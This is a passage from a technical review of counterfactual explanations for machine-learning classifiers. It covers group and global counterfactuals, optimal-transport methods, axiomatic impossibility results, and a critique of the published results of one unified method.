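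Carrizosa, Ramírez-Ayerbe and Romero Morales (2024), in *Mathematical Optimization Modelling for Group Counterfactual Explanations*, compare the task to choosing sites for warehouses and deciding which customers each one should serve. The customers correspond to refused instances, the warehouses to counterfactuals, and the transport costs to how much each person's features must change. Each counterfactual must also lie where the model gives the desired output.

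### The programme and its allocation rules

For N refused instances xᵢ and R counterfactuals x′ᵣ, their programme is

minimise over x′ and z:  Σᵢ Σᵣ zᵢᵣ ‖xᵢ − x′ᵣ‖²

subject to  P(x′ᵣ) ≥ ν for every r,  Σᵣ zᵢᵣ = 1 for every i,  and zᵢᵣ is 0 or 1

Here P(x′ᵣ) is the model's probability of the desired output, and ν is the lowest probability that counts as success. The variable zᵢᵣ is 1 if instance i is matched with counterfactual r. Each row of z contains a single 1, like each row of the selection matrix S in Furman and colleagues' formula, but the 1 in z selects a destination instead of a change.

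Carrizosa and colleagues propose solving the programme by alternately finding the best counterfactual for each subgroup and reassigning each instance to its nearest counterfactual. For the toy lender that requires 10 on either score, with R = 2, suppose A and B start in one subgroup and C in another. The best approved point for A and B is (10, 4.5), and C's is (10, 2). A is closer to (10, 2), so A joins C. The best points are now (10, 2) for A and C and (2, 10) for B, and nobody gains by switching. On harder problems, the procedure can stop at a matching that isn't the best overall.

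The paper distinguishes four allocation rules. Their names put the counterfactuals first, so "one-for-many" means one counterfactual for many instances. (In its housing example, the paper reverses the name and calls three shared counterfactuals "many-for-one".)

| Allocation rule | What it matches | Example at the toy lender |
|---|---|---|
| One-for-one | A separate counterfactual for each instance | (10, 2) for A, (2, 10) for B, (10, 2) for C |
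| Many-for-one | Several counterfactuals for one instance | (2, 10) or (10, 7) for B |
| One-for-many | A few counterfactuals, each for a subgroup | (10, 2) for A and C, (2, 10) for B |
| One-for-all | One counterfactual for the whole group | (10, 3.7) for A, B and C |

One-for-one, one-for-many and one-for-all correspond to the local, group-wise and global scales if a shared destination counts as a shared explanation. The last row shows the drawback of shared destinations noted earlier, because B would have to give up savings to reach (10, 3.7).

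One-for-one matching normally splits into separate local problems, but linking constraints can make their solutions depend on each other. Carrizosa and colleagues tested this on ten houses from a Boston dataset that a logistic regression had classed as low-priced. The separate explanations changed five different features in total. Penalising the number of features changed anywhere in the group reduced this to two. Another constraint limits the distance between two counterfactuals to a fixed multiple of the distance between their original instances, so that similar instances get similar counterfactuals. For two houses and a random forest, it reduced the distance between the counterfactuals from 0.51 to 0.46.

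### The fewest counterfactuals that cover everyone

The programme needs R in advance, and people who share a counterfactual may have to change different features to reach it. In *One-for-many Counterfactual Explanations by Column Generation*, Lodi and Ramírez-Ayerbe (2024) instead look for the smallest number of counterfactuals that covers everyone. They let the people who share a counterfactual change only a common set of at most T features, so each person must already match it on all the others. At the toy lender, T = 1 requires two counterfactuals, while T = 2 requires only one because everyone can then reach any approved profile.

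The possible counterfactuals are far too numerous to list, and choosing a few good ones is NP-hard, as it is for actions. This doesn't rule out exact answers in practice. According to Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for such problems between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. Lodi and Ramírez-Ayerbe use column generation, which starts with a short list and adds only candidates that could improve the result:

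1. Give each person their own counterfactual.
2. Find the smallest selection from the list that covers everyone, allowing fractions of a counterfactual. The solution also gives each person a price, which reflects how much covering them adds to the total.
3. Search for a new counterfactual that covers people whose prices add up to more than 1. Add it to the list and return to step 2. If there is none, choose whole counterfactuals from the list.

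Suppose T = 1 and the list starts with (10, 2) for A alone, (2, 10) for B and (11, 2) for C. Each person's dual value is 1. The dual values of A and C add up to 2, so the search adds the option of using (10, 2) for both. Their dual values then add up to 1, and no counterfactual covers B together with anyone else, so the search stops with two counterfactuals.

In tests with logistic regression on COMPAS, which has five features, nine counterfactuals covered 100 people when each subgroup could change at most two features. A solver given the whole problem at once still needed 16 after an hour. For 50 people, raising the limit from two features to three cut the number of counterfactuals from nine to four.

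Sharing was much harder on German Credit, which has 20 features. When each person could change at most five features, Lodi and Ramírez-Ayerbe needed 90 counterfactuals for 100 people, since anyone sharing one had to match it on the other 15. Allowing 15 changes reduced the number to 11, but advice that may involve 15 of 20 features is hard to follow. Both runs reached the time limit, so smaller numbers may be possible. Shared counterfactuals therefore suit data with few features. Two people can share a change such as "+3 income" however much they differ otherwise.

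### From assignment to transport

The matching so far lets any number of people move to the same profile, which is unrealistic when places are limited. *Optimal Transport Group Counterfactual Explanations* gives the example of home buyers who are all directed to the same nearest affordable house.

Suppose A, B and C each stand for two identical applicants, and the lender has room for three people at (10, 2) and three at (2, 10). The table shows the arrangement with the smallest total change, counted in points gained or given up, with the change per person in brackets.

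| | Move to (10, 2) | Move to (2, 10) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (cost 2) | 0 (cost 14) | 2 |
| B | 0 (cost 13) | 2 (cost 3) | 2 |
| C | 1 (cost 3) | 1 (cost 13) | 2 |
| Places | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The total cost is 26 points, compared with 16 if places were unlimited. Such a table is called a coupling, or transport plan, and finding the cheapest one is the basic problem of optimal transport:

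minimise over π:  Σᵢ Σᵣ πᵢᵣ c(xᵢ, x′ᵣ)  subject to  Σᵣ πᵢᵣ = pᵢ,  Σᵢ πᵢᵣ = qᵣ  and  πᵢᵣ ≥ 0

The pᵢ are the row totals, the qᵣ are the column totals, and c is the cost of a move. A coupling relaxes the 0-or-1 matching by allowing fractions. If A, B and C were single applicants, each with a third of the total weight, C's weight would be split equally between the two profiles. Such a split makes sense for a population but gives C no usable advice. A transport map sends each starting point to a single destination. When both lists have the same length and all their entries have equal weight, at least one minimum-cost coupling is a one-to-one matching, so no weight has to be split.

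The cost of the minimum-cost coupling also measures how different two distributions are. When the cost function is squared Euclidean distance, the square root of this minimum is the 2-Wasserstein distance. Carrizosa and colleagues suggest using this distance as a linking constraint, to keep the group's counterfactuals distributed much like the originals.

*Collective Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) uses transport to model competition for places. Its objective adds the individual costs to a penalty for moving people to a distribution unlike that of the approved class. Because a mismatch is penalized but not forbidden, the method can leave some places over- or under-filled when filling them exactly would raise the individual costs by more than it lowers the penalty.

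### Aiming at a distribution of outputs

You, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Counterfactual Explanations With Optimal Transport*, do not require each person to be approved. They ask how a population's features would have to differ for the model's outputs, taken together, to follow a chosen distribution Y*. They look for a changed population X′ that solves

maximise over X′ and P:  P

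subject to  P ≤ Pr[SW²(X, X′) < Uₓ],  P ≤ Pr[W²(f(X′), Y*) < U_y]  and  P ≥ 1 − α/2

W² is the squared Wasserstein distance between the outputs and the target, and SW² is a version for data with many features. Uₓ and U_y are the upper limits on the distances. The probabilities account for the data being only a sample.

Outputs are single numbers, so the optimal coupling matches the lowest output with the lowest target value, the next lowest with the next, and so on. SW² projects the features onto many random directions, matches the projected values along each direction in the same way, and averages the results.

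In one experiment, You and colleagues took 100 applicants from German Credit and set a target of very low risk. A neural network's average predicted risk for the group fell from 31.3% to 17.5%, while the feature distributions stayed similar. This could help a bank plan a change in its customer base, but it doesn't guarantee a lower risk for any particular applicant. For example, suppose two applicants have predicted risks of 20% and 40%, and the target is one applicant at 10% and one at 20%. The group meets the target if the second applicant drops to 10% and the first stays at 20%.

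Even when the target is approval for everyone, some people may not be approved, because U_y allows some distance from the target. In six tests on HELOC and COMPAS with this target, the method got between 91.2% and 100% of people approved. In the terms used earlier for the three scales, a distributional explanation can be weaker than a set of local explanations, one for each person, since it may leave some people with no successful action.

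The input side has a similar gap. If A and B swapped scores, SW² would be zero, although both would have changed a great deal. SW² also pairs people separately for each direction, so no single coupling shows who becomes whom. In practice, the search starts near the original data and adjusts each row gradually, so a row can still be traced to a person, but the objective doesn't require this.

This may partly explain a contrast in the results. On HELOC with a neural network, the method got 98.1% of people approved, and GLOBE-CE got 96.2%. The method's changed population was much closer to the original in transport distance (0.202 against 8.521), but its cost by the measure used for AReS was almost seven times as high (22.87 against 3.35).

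The search used by You and colleagues follows gradients, so it can't handle tree ensembles. *DISCOVER* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) keeps their objective but replaces the search. Both distances are sums over people, so each person can be scored by their contribution to the total. In each round, DISCOVER changes only the k people with the highest scores. It generates several altered populations and keeps the best, or the current one if none is better. On COMPAS with a support vector machine, changing three people per round gave steady progress, while changing ten caused large fluctuations.

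With tree ensembles, DISCOVER's outputs were closer to the target than those of AReS, DiCE and GLOBE-CE on COMPAS and German Credit. On HELOC, GLOBE-CE's outputs were closer than DISCOVER's, with an output distance of 0.114 against 0.160, but it moved the features much farther, with an input distance of 6.663 against 0.051. The HELOC result, from Gu and colleagues' table, contradicts their statement that DISCOVER was closest in every tree-ensemble setting.

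### One transport map for a group

*Optimal Transport Group Counterfactual Explanations* restores the requirement that each person in the group succeed. It replaces the list of counterfactuals with a single function, in the simplest case

g(x) = Ax + b

where A is a matrix and b is a vector. The method chooses A and b to minimise the average squared distance between x and g(x), while every member of the group must reach the desired output. For 200 people and ten features, separate counterfactuals take 2,000 numbers to write down. A map with a symmetric A takes 65, and one that only rescales and shifts the group takes 11.

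Several earlier kinds of explanation are special cases of this formula. If A is the identity matrix, everyone receives the same action b. If A is zero, everyone moves to the same destination b. For a linear classifier, one choice of A and b also gives every refused person their nearest counterfactual. For the second toy lender, which requires a total of 12, it is

new income = 6 + (income − savings) / 2

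new savings = 6 + (savings − income) / 2

The formula sends A to (9, 3), B to (3.5, 8.5) and C to (8.5, 3.5), the nearest approved points in Euclidean distance. The new applicant D, at (2, 6), moves to (4, 8) and is also approved. The formula is a global explanation, and each person's result is a local one.

A single affine map works less well when the boundary bends. At the original lender, one map can send A, B and C to their nearest approved points, but it then sends D to (3.6, 8.4), a point the lender refuses. The paper's version with several maps, one for each cluster in the group, could help.

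The nearest-point map also moves people closer together. At the second lender, it would send applicants at (8, 2) and (7, 1) to the same point, (9, 3). To prevent this, the paper requires the distance between any two counterfactuals to be between 1/K and K times the distance between the original points. If A is symmetric with no negative stretching factors, K = 1 allows only the identity matrix, so everyone gets the same action. As K grows, the map can approach the nearest point for everyone, so with a linear classifier, K controls how far the map can move from a shared action towards separate local counterfactuals.

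The experiments used logistic regression and 300 groups from 15 datasets with only numerical features. At K = 5, the cost of the more flexible maps was less than 10% higher than that of separate local counterfactuals. The researchers also imposed the same spacing rule on individually chosen counterfactuals. That problem is not convex, and the solver failed in about 35% of cases. When it succeeded, it found counterfactuals with a lower cost than any of the maps, but took about 1,000 times as long.

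To test the maps on new people, the researchers fitted each one to 90% of a group and applied it to the rest. Maps that preserved the group's shape had the highest validity, close to 1 for the map that only rescales and shifts. A shared action failed for D earlier, but D was farther from the boundary than anyone in the sample of three. A new person is much less likely to be farther out than everyone in a group of up to 200 similar people. Preserving the shape also moves many people well past the boundary, so the higher validity comes with larger changes.

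### Reading a coupling

A map with few numbers can still be hard to read, because each new value may depend on every old one. The paper on group maps therefore summarises its maps with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which. For a group of Californian houses that the model classed as cheap, the new latitude was roughly

−0.8 − 0.27 · longitude + 0.83 · latitude + 0.15 · K

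with latitude and longitude in standardised units. This reveals that the model associates higher prices with locations farther south. An auditor can use that information, although the owner of a house can't move it.

Without a formula, a reader depends on summaries of the coupling. *A Consistent Extension of Discrete Optimal Transport Maps for Machine Learning Applications* (2021) describes FlipTest, a fairness-auditing method that matches members of two groups, lists the people whose decision differs from their match's, and ranks the features associated with the difference. *Joint distribution-informed shapely values for sparse counterfactual explanations* uses a coupling between originals and counterfactuals to find a smaller set of changes. You et al. plot each feature's distribution before and after, but these plots can hide individual changes. If person A's savings rose from 2 to 7 and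 person B's fell from 7 to 2, the savings plot would stay the same.

A coupling also shows which people can be paired with little change to their features, but a person might really change in a different way. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) proves that transport maps agree with the counterfactuals of a causal model in specific cases, so interpreting a coupling causally requires evidence that one of those cases applies.

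A coupling can still show which applicants must change most under an arrangement. In the table with limited places, the two A applicants must move 4 points in total, the two B applicants 6, and the two C applicants 16. One C applicant must move 3 points and the other, with identical scores, 13. The model treats them identically and would approve either at (10, 2). The difference arises because places are limited and moving an A applicant to (2, 10) instead would take even more points. A planner needs to know this, but a C applicant who asks why the model refused them still needs the local answer, which is +3 income.

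## What axioms say about joining local and global

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, by Amgoud and Cooper, helps show when one explanation can serve both an individual and a whole class. They list nine axioms, or properties that people might want from counterfactual explanations, and prove which of them can hold together.

### The nine axioms

Their example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity.

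| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

A *query* consists of the features with their possible values, a classifier f, and the instance x whose decision needs explaining. An *explainer* L maps each query to a set of explanations, L(x). Each explanation E is a list of feature values, such as {hot} or {mild, climbing}, with at most one value per feature.

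In the table below, x \ y means the values of x that y lacks, and x[E] is x with its values changed to those in E. Core(c) is the set of values that every instance in class c has. Every beach day is hot, so Core(beach) = {hot}. The mountain days have no value in common, and neither do the cinema days, so both cores are empty.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Every query has an explanation | L(x) ≠ ∅ |
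| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty | ∅ ∉ L(x) |
| Equivalence | Instances with the same decision have the same explanations | if f(x) = f(y), then L(x) = L(y) |
| Feasibility | E contains only values that x has | E ⊆ x |
| Coreness | E contains only values that everyone in x's class has | E ⊆ Core(f(x)) |
| Sceptical Validity | Replacing exactly the values in E changes the decision, whatever the new values are | f(y) ≠ f(x) for every y with x \ y = E |
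| Novelty | E contains only values that x lacks | E ∩ x = ∅ |
| Weak Validity | Giving x the values in E changes the decision | f(x[E]) ≠ f(x) |
| Strong Validity | No instance with the values in E gets x's decision | f(y) ≠ f(x) for every y with E ⊆ y |

Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness come from an earlier paper, *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (2022). Equivalence is the axiom most closely tied to scale, because it assigns explanations to a class rather than to an instance.

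### Five types of counterfactual

A counterfactual can refer to something present ("if it had not been hot, we would not have gone to the beach") or to something absent ("if it had been hot, we would not have gone to the cinema"). Amgoud and Cooper call the first a necessary reason and the second a sufficient reason. They give five sets of axioms and prove that an explainer satisfies each set if and only if it returns only explanations of one corresponding type.

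The table gives the explanations for three days. For sufficient reasons, it lists only those with a single value.

| Type | Defining axioms | Hot, climbing (beach) | Mild, climbing (mountain) | Freezing, reading (cinema) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Coreness, Non-Triviality | {hot} | none | none |
| Local necessary | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | {hot}, {hot, climbing} | {mild}, {climbing} | none |
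| Global sufficient | Strong Validity | {mild}, {freezing} | {hot}, {reading} | {hot} |
| Sceptical local sufficient | Novelty, Strong Validity | {mild}, {freezing} | {hot}, {reading} | {hot} |
| Credulous local sufficient | Novelty, Weak Validity | {mild}, {freezing} | {hot}, {freezing}, {reading}, {skiing} | {hot}, {skiing} |

On the mild day with a climber, {mild} is a local necessary reason because a hot day would have led to the beach and a freezing one to the cinema. It isn't a global necessary reason for the mountain, because a freezing day with a skier also leads there.

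The same day shows the difference between sceptical and credulous reasons. Friends who like reading never go to the mountain, whatever the temperature, so {reading} is a sceptical reason. {freezing} and {skiing} are only credulous reasons, because either change alone leads to the cinema but both together lead back to the mountain.

Global and sceptical sufficient reasons differ when a reason has more than one value. For the freezing day with a reader, {freezing, skiing} is a global sufficient reason against the cinema but not a sceptical local reason, because the day is already freezing.

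Only global sufficient reasons and credulous local reasons exist for every query. According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing counterfactual methods give credulous reasons. They also prove that any explainer satisfying Success, Novelty and Weak Validity is equivalent to one that ranks all possible lists of values, with the valid changes at the top, and returns the best. Methods that look for the closest counterfactual rank the valid changes by distance.

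Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons suit people better when they exist, because they are short and a single one covers many possible changes. They base this on earlier research about human explanation and did not test it on users. Necessary reasons are rare when features are numerical. The original toy lender requires a score of 10 on either income or savings, and A has an income of 8 and savings of 2. The lender would still refuse A if income were 7, savings were 3, or both, so A's refusal has no necessary reason.

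### When a whole class can share an answer

Amgoud and Cooper prove seven impossibility results, two of which concern sharing an explanation across a class. The first is that no explainer can satisfy Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility for every query. Two of the cinema days show why:

1. One day is freezing with a climber, and the other is mild with a reader. They have no value in common.
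2. By Success and Non-Triviality, each day has an explanation, and it isn't empty.
3. By Equivalence, the two days have the same explanations.
4. By Feasibility, a shared explanation contains only values that both days have. There are none, so it would have to be empty, which contradicts step 2.

The second result replaces Feasibility with Novelty, so that explanations contain only values the instance lacks. The proof uses two yes/no features and a classifier that outputs 1 when they are equal. The instances (0, 0) and (1, 1) are in the same class and together contain every possible value, so a shared explanation made of values that neither has would again be empty.

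These results rule out an explainer that works for every classifier, but a particular class may still have a shared explanation. By the same reasoning, the members of a class can share an explanation made of present values exactly when they all have some value in common. They can share one made of new values exactly when some value never occurs in the class. Strong Validity then holds automatically, because an instance with that value can't belong to the class.

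The friend classifier passes the test for new values in all three classes. {hot} works against both the cinema and the mountain, and {mild} works against the beach.

The two toy lenders differ on this test. The original lender never refuses anyone with an income of 10, so "income 10" can serve as everyone's explanation. The second lender requires a total of 12. Suppose scores are whole numbers from 0 to 11. This lender then refuses anyone with savings of 0, whatever their income, and anyone with an income of 0, whatever their savings. Every value therefore belongs to some refused applicant, and no list of new values can serve them all. No list of present values can serve everyone at either lender, because A (8, 2) and B (2, 7) have no values in common.

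### From global reasons to local ones

Amgoud and Cooper also prove a link between global and local explanations. If E is a global sufficient reason against x's decision, then removing from E the values x already has leaves a credulous local reason for x. Every credulous local reason arises in this way.

At the second lender, for example, {income 10, savings 2} is a global sufficient reason against refusal. A already has savings of 2, so A's local reason is {income 10}. But {income 10} alone is not a global sufficient reason, because the lender would still refuse someone with an income of 10 and no savings.

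In the first half of the proof, giving x all the values in E produces an instance that contains E, so its decision must differ from x's. The values that changed are those in E that x lacked.

The second half shows only a weak link, because the global reason in its proof may describe just one possible input. Applying any local reason to x gives a complete instance y with a different decision. Only y contains all of y's values, so y counts as a global sufficient reason. Removing the values it shares with x gives back the local reason. For the hot day with a climber, six of the eight global sufficient reasons are complete instances.

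Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, make the link more informative by adding to each local change a *support*, which is a list of existing values that must stay the same. The remaining features can take any value without affecting the new decision. If the second lender also recorded age but ignored it, A's explanation would be "change income to 10 and keep savings at 2, at any age".

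Their algorithm first finds a minimal set of features whose change alters the decision. It then goes through the unchanged features one by one, freeing those it can. They prove that the changed values and the support together form a reason with no superfluous values, so a complete instance can be a reason only if every value is needed.

They tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets. With tree ensembles, 58.3% of features were free on average, and only 0.2% of explanations covered a single point. With small neural networks, 17.4% of features were free, and 21.8% of explanations covered a single point. Choosing counterfactuals farther from the decision boundary raised the networks' share of free features to 22.2% and lowered their share of single-point explanations to 11.8%.

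Even so, a typical network explanation was narrow. It changed about two features and kept about 20 others at their exact values. When most of those 20 or so features are continuous, very few other people will match all of them.

### Naming features instead of values

An explanation that names only features avoids both impossibility results, because every instance has a temperature even if no temperature is common to all. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a global contrastive reason as a set of features S with which every decision can be changed:

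for every x there is a z such that f(x with the features in S taken from z) ≠ f(x)

In the friend example, {temperature} is such a set. Any hot day can become mild, which rules out the beach, and any other day can become hot, which leads to the beach. {activity} is not such a set, because hot days always lead to the beach. Such a set always exists, since changing every feature can produce any decision. But it doesn't specify which new values to aim for, and different people may need different ones.

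*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows how to build these sets from local explanations of why a decision was made. The method lists, for each instance, the sets of features that settle the decision once their values are fixed. The smallest set that shares at least one feature with each of them, across all instances, is also the smallest global contrastive reason. In the example, temperature alone settles the decision on hot days, while all other days require both features. Temperature appears in every set, so {temperature} is the smallest global contrastive reason. This link is more informative than the one through complete instances, but it requires local explanations for every possible input.

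### How hard the explanations are to compute

Amgoud and Cooper study the computing time for classifiers written as logical formulas with yes/no features. Checking a credulous local reason takes only one evaluation of the classifier. Checking a global reason, whether necessary or sufficient, is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The check has to rule out exceptions among all possible inputs, and the number of inputs doubles with each added feature.

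When features are binary, finding a reason is NP-hard for every type except sceptical local sufficient reasons. For these, one can flip every feature at once and check whether the decision changes. If some set of new values guarantees a different decision, the fully flipped instance contains that set, so it must get a different decision too. This test fails when features have more than two values, and the problem is then NP-hard as well.

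Finding a global sufficient reason takes one call to a solver for logical formulas, the same as finding a credulous local one. The solver only has to find one instance with a different decision, because a complete instance counts as a global reason. This loose definition also weakens the link between the local and global scales.

Global explanations can even be easier to find than local ones if they allow exceptions. Bassan and colleagues also consider a version in which the chosen features vary at random and the measure is how often the decision changes. In this version, adding a feature can make a local explanation worse. For example, the decision for a climber on a freezing day is the cinema. If all values are equally likely, varying the temperature changes that decision in two cases out of three, but varying the activity as well changes it in only five out of nine.

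However, the rate averaged over all nine days rises from 0.59 to 0.64. Bassan and colleagues prove that this average never falls when features are added, so a search can start with all the features and drop them one at a time while the rate stays high enough. If a fixed dataset supplies the random values, the search takes polynomial time for any model whose predictions are quick to compute, including neural networks, though the local version remains NP-hard.

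### Limits of the axioms

Amgoud and Cooper's axioms apply to features with finitely many values, and they treat those values as labels without order or distance. Which explanations exist can therefore depend on how the data is recorded. If the original lender records each score only as "low" (below 10) or "high", every refused applicant has a low income, and "low income" becomes a global necessary reason for refusal. But A, B and C are then identical, and the records no longer show how far each is from approval. Ignatiev and colleagues' method also treats an explanation as a list of values, but it doesn't require features to have finitely many values.

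The axioms also have no level between the instance and the class. Equivalence could instead apply within chosen groups, which would make shared answers easier to find. At the second lender, no new value suits every possible refused applicant, but "income 10" would suit a group of A, B and C, because none of them has that income and it would get all three approved.

Amgoud and Cooper define explanations as lists of values, not changes, which is the most important limit when comparing their framework with others. At the second lender, adding 3 to income gets A, B and C approved. In the shift-vector formula, this is one action for all three. Under Amgoud and Cooper's definition, it is three different explanations, {income 11}, {income 5} and {income 10}, so it violates Equivalence. Adding 6 to both scores, up to the maximum of 11, even works for every refused applicant at this lender. The impossibility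 results therefore don't refute the shift-vector formula.

Axioms show that "global" can refer to different kinds of claim. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings within logic-based work. A conditional global explanation becomes a local one for any instance that satisfies its condition. For example, "hot days never lead to the cinema" becomes a local explanation for each hot day. A categorical global explanation describes the whole classifier, for example by listing all the differences between two classes.

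A global shift vector is a single change that is meant to work for everyone in a given population. That claim doesn't follow from a global sufficient reason, which gives no common amount to add. It also doesn't imply a global sufficient reason, because it guarantees nothing for new applicants.

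## How one method performs at each scale

In theory, a search with more vectors to choose from never gives a worse result. With the matrix formula, researchers can test this by running one method at all three scales on the same data. Furman and colleagues ran these experiments, but they mostly compared the method at each scale with other methods and hardly compared the scales with each other.

They used six datasets. Blobs and Moons are artificial and have two features each. Law has three features, Wine has 13, the HELOC credit data has 23, and Digits, a set of small images of handwritten digits, has 64. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network, tested on five splits of the data (folds), and averaged the results. Some of these tests were very small. In an earlier version of the paper, which used four of the datasets, each Wine fold had about 12 wines to explain,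 compared with about 100 cases for Blobs and Moons and more than 200 for Law.

The global baselines were GLOBE-CE, GLANCE restricted to one group, and AReS (on HELOC only). The group-wise baselines were GLANCE, T-CREx and a method labelled EA. The local baselines included Wachter and colleagues' method and DiCE, as well as PPCEF and CCHVAE, which take the data distribution into account. In the results below, plausibility is the share of counterfactuals whose estimated density reaches the threshold.

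### Comparison with other methods

The unified method reached a validity of 1.00 in 35 of the 36 combinations of dataset, classifier and scale. The exception was the global setting on Moons with the neural network, where validity was 0.91.

Plausibility is also high at the local scale. With the neural network, the unified method scored 1.00 on all six datasets, and PPCEF scored between 0.98 and 1.00. With logistic regression on Moons, the unified method scored 0.88 and PPCEF scored 1.00.

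PPCEF often changed the original instances less than the unified method did. With logistic regression, its counterfactuals were closer on five of the six datasets. On HELOC, both methods had perfect validity and plausibility, but PPCEF's average distance was 0.23 and the unified method's was 0.44. The unified method's local case solves almost the same problem as PPCEF, so the gap must come from the settings or the search.

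The global results are more mixed. The table shows the neural network results for the five datasets on which GLOBE-CE worked. Distances can be compared only within a dataset.

| Dataset | GLOBE-CE: validity, distance, plausibility | Unified method: validity, distance, plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 0.99, 0.25, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.48, 0.92 |
| Law | 1.00, 0.22, 0.37 | 1.00, 0.38, 0.79 |
| Moons | 1.00, 0.30, 0.00 | 0.91, 0.45, 0.63 |
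| Wine | 1.00, 0.73, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.73, 0.95 |
| HELOC | 1.00, 0.52, 0.17 | 1.00, 0.36, 0.46 |

GLOBE-CE found closer counterfactuals than the unified method on Blobs, Law and Moons, and had higher validity on Moons. The unified method's counterfactuals were far more plausible on every dataset, but GLOBE-CE is not designed to produce plausible ones. The plausibility measure also favours the unified method, whose search directly penalises densities below the threshold.

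An isolation forest is a more independent check. It scores how hard a point is to separate from the rest of the data, and more normal points score higher. The unified method still scored higher on four of the five datasets, and the two methods tied on Law at 0.01.

### Errors in the published tables

The unified method's published group-wise results for logistic regression match its results for the neural network on every dataset, including the number of groups and the running times. On HELOC, for example, both classifiers are listed with 16.8 groups and 169.58 seconds. Two different classifiers are very unlikely to have the same running time to a hundredth of a second, so one set of results is almost certainly a copy of the other. The group-wise results therefore cover only one classifier, and it is unclear which, so they don't show that the method works equally well with both.

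T-CREx's distances can't be used for any ranking, and its validity figures are doubtful too. On Blobs, it has a validity of 1.00 at a distance of 0.00, but a counterfactual at zero distance is the original input, which by definition doesn't get the desired output. With the neural network, its distances are also smaller on every dataset than those of Wachter and colleagues' method, which looks for the nearest counterfactual. The researchers had to convert the regions T-CREx returns to points to measure distance, and this conversion may have introduced the error.

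The number of groups doesn't depend on that conversion. T-CREx produced many more groups than Furman and colleagues' method on Digits (91 against 2.8) and Wine (15.4 against 1), but fewer on Moons (6 against 10.8), so their statement that T-CREx produces many more groups doesn't hold for all three datasets.

The cost figures contain another apparent copying error. With the neural network, the method's global and local costs are identical on both HELOC and Wine, including the standard deviations, although the distances differ. The cosine similarity listed for one ablation, a test that changes or removes part of the method, is also wrong, since it is 7.72 and a cosine can't exceed 1.

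These problems also affect the significance tests. Furman and colleagues report significant differences among methods on all 14 measures they tested, with a p-value of 2.65 × 10⁻¹⁵ for group-wise distance. With four methods and 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, the usual form of their test can't give a p-value below about 7 × 10⁻⁸. They therefore probably counted each fold as a separate observation, which weakens the evidence because the folds share most of their training data. If they also counted the copied results twice, the group-wise evidence is even weaker.

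### The three scales compared

The next table compares the unified method's results at the local, group and global scales. Each entry gives plausibility and average distance. The global and local results are for the neural network, while the group-wise results could be for either classifier.

| Dataset | Global | Group-wise | Average number of groups | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 0.92 at 0.48 | 0.78 at 0.46 | 1.6 | 1.00 at 0.39 |
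| Moons | 0.63 at 0.45 | 0.92 at 0.46 | 10.8 | 1.00 at 0.30 |
| Law | 0.79 at 0.38 | 0.74 at 0.36 | 4.4 | 1.00 at 0.32 |
| Wine | 0.95 at 0.73 | 0.72 at 0.81 | 1.0 | 1.00 at 0.69 |
| HELOC | 0.46 at 0.36 | 0.07 at 0.48 | 16.8 | 1.00 at 0.47 |
| Digits | 0.72 at 17.08 | 0.36 at 16.35 | 2.8 | 1.00 at 11.41 |

The local setting produced the most plausible counterfactuals on every dataset and the closest ones on all but HELOC. On HELOC, the global counterfactuals were closer, but fewer than half were plausible.

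The local setting was also the fastest. On HELOC with the neural network, it took 20 seconds, compared with 32 for global and about 170 for group-wise. Computing time is therefore no reason to prefer a shared explanation, at least with this method, because the search adjusts all the shift vectors at once and giving each person a separate vector adds little work.

Group-wise plausibility was lower than global plausibility on every dataset except Moons. This is surprising because a group-wise search can return any global solution by putting everyone in one group. The pattern is the same if the group-wise results belong to logistic regression, whose global plausibility was 0.46 on HELOC, 0.59 on Moons and between 0.69 and 0.95 on the others.

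In the earlier version of the paper, plausibility with the neural network was lowest for one shared direction and higher for groups and separate vectors, as one would expect. The three scores were 0.71, 0.98 and 1.00 on Moons, and 0.66, 1.00 and 1.00 on Wine. Blobs and Law followed the same pattern. But the groups were so small that the group explanations were close to local ones. Law had about 37 groups for 236 students, and Wine had about five for 12 wines.

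The same version also separated shared actions from shared directions. With logistic regression and no density penalty, the average distances were as follows.

| Dataset | One action | One direction | Separate vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Moons | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Wine | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

Law and Moons have two classes, so the boundary here is straight. As the theory predicts, sharing a direction added no distance, while sharing one action roughly doubled or tripled it. The shared direction even gave slightly closer counterfactuals than the separate vectors did. That would be impossible if the local search had found everyone's nearest counterfactual, so the search is inexact even in this simple case.

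### Why groups did worse than a single direction

Furman and colleagues' objective penalises how far counterfactuals fall below the density threshold, not how many do, so a solution can score better on the objective but have lower plausibility. This may have happened on the Law dataset, where the group-wise counterfactuals were slightly closer to the original points and had a higher average log-density than the global ones.

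The HELOC results don't fit this explanation. Compared with the global solution, the group-wise one was farther from the original inputs (0.48 against 0.36), had a much lower average log-density (11.72 against 29.25) and was no more valid. The terms that encourage clear membership and few groups don't explain the choice either, because both are at their minimum when everyone shares one vector. Either the diversity term counted against the global solution, or the search missed a better solution that was available to it.

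An ablation supports this view. Furman and colleagues switched parts of the objective on and off. They appear to have used the HELOC dataset, because the results match the method's group-wise results on it.

| Terms in use besides distance | Validity | Plausibility | Distance | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 510 |
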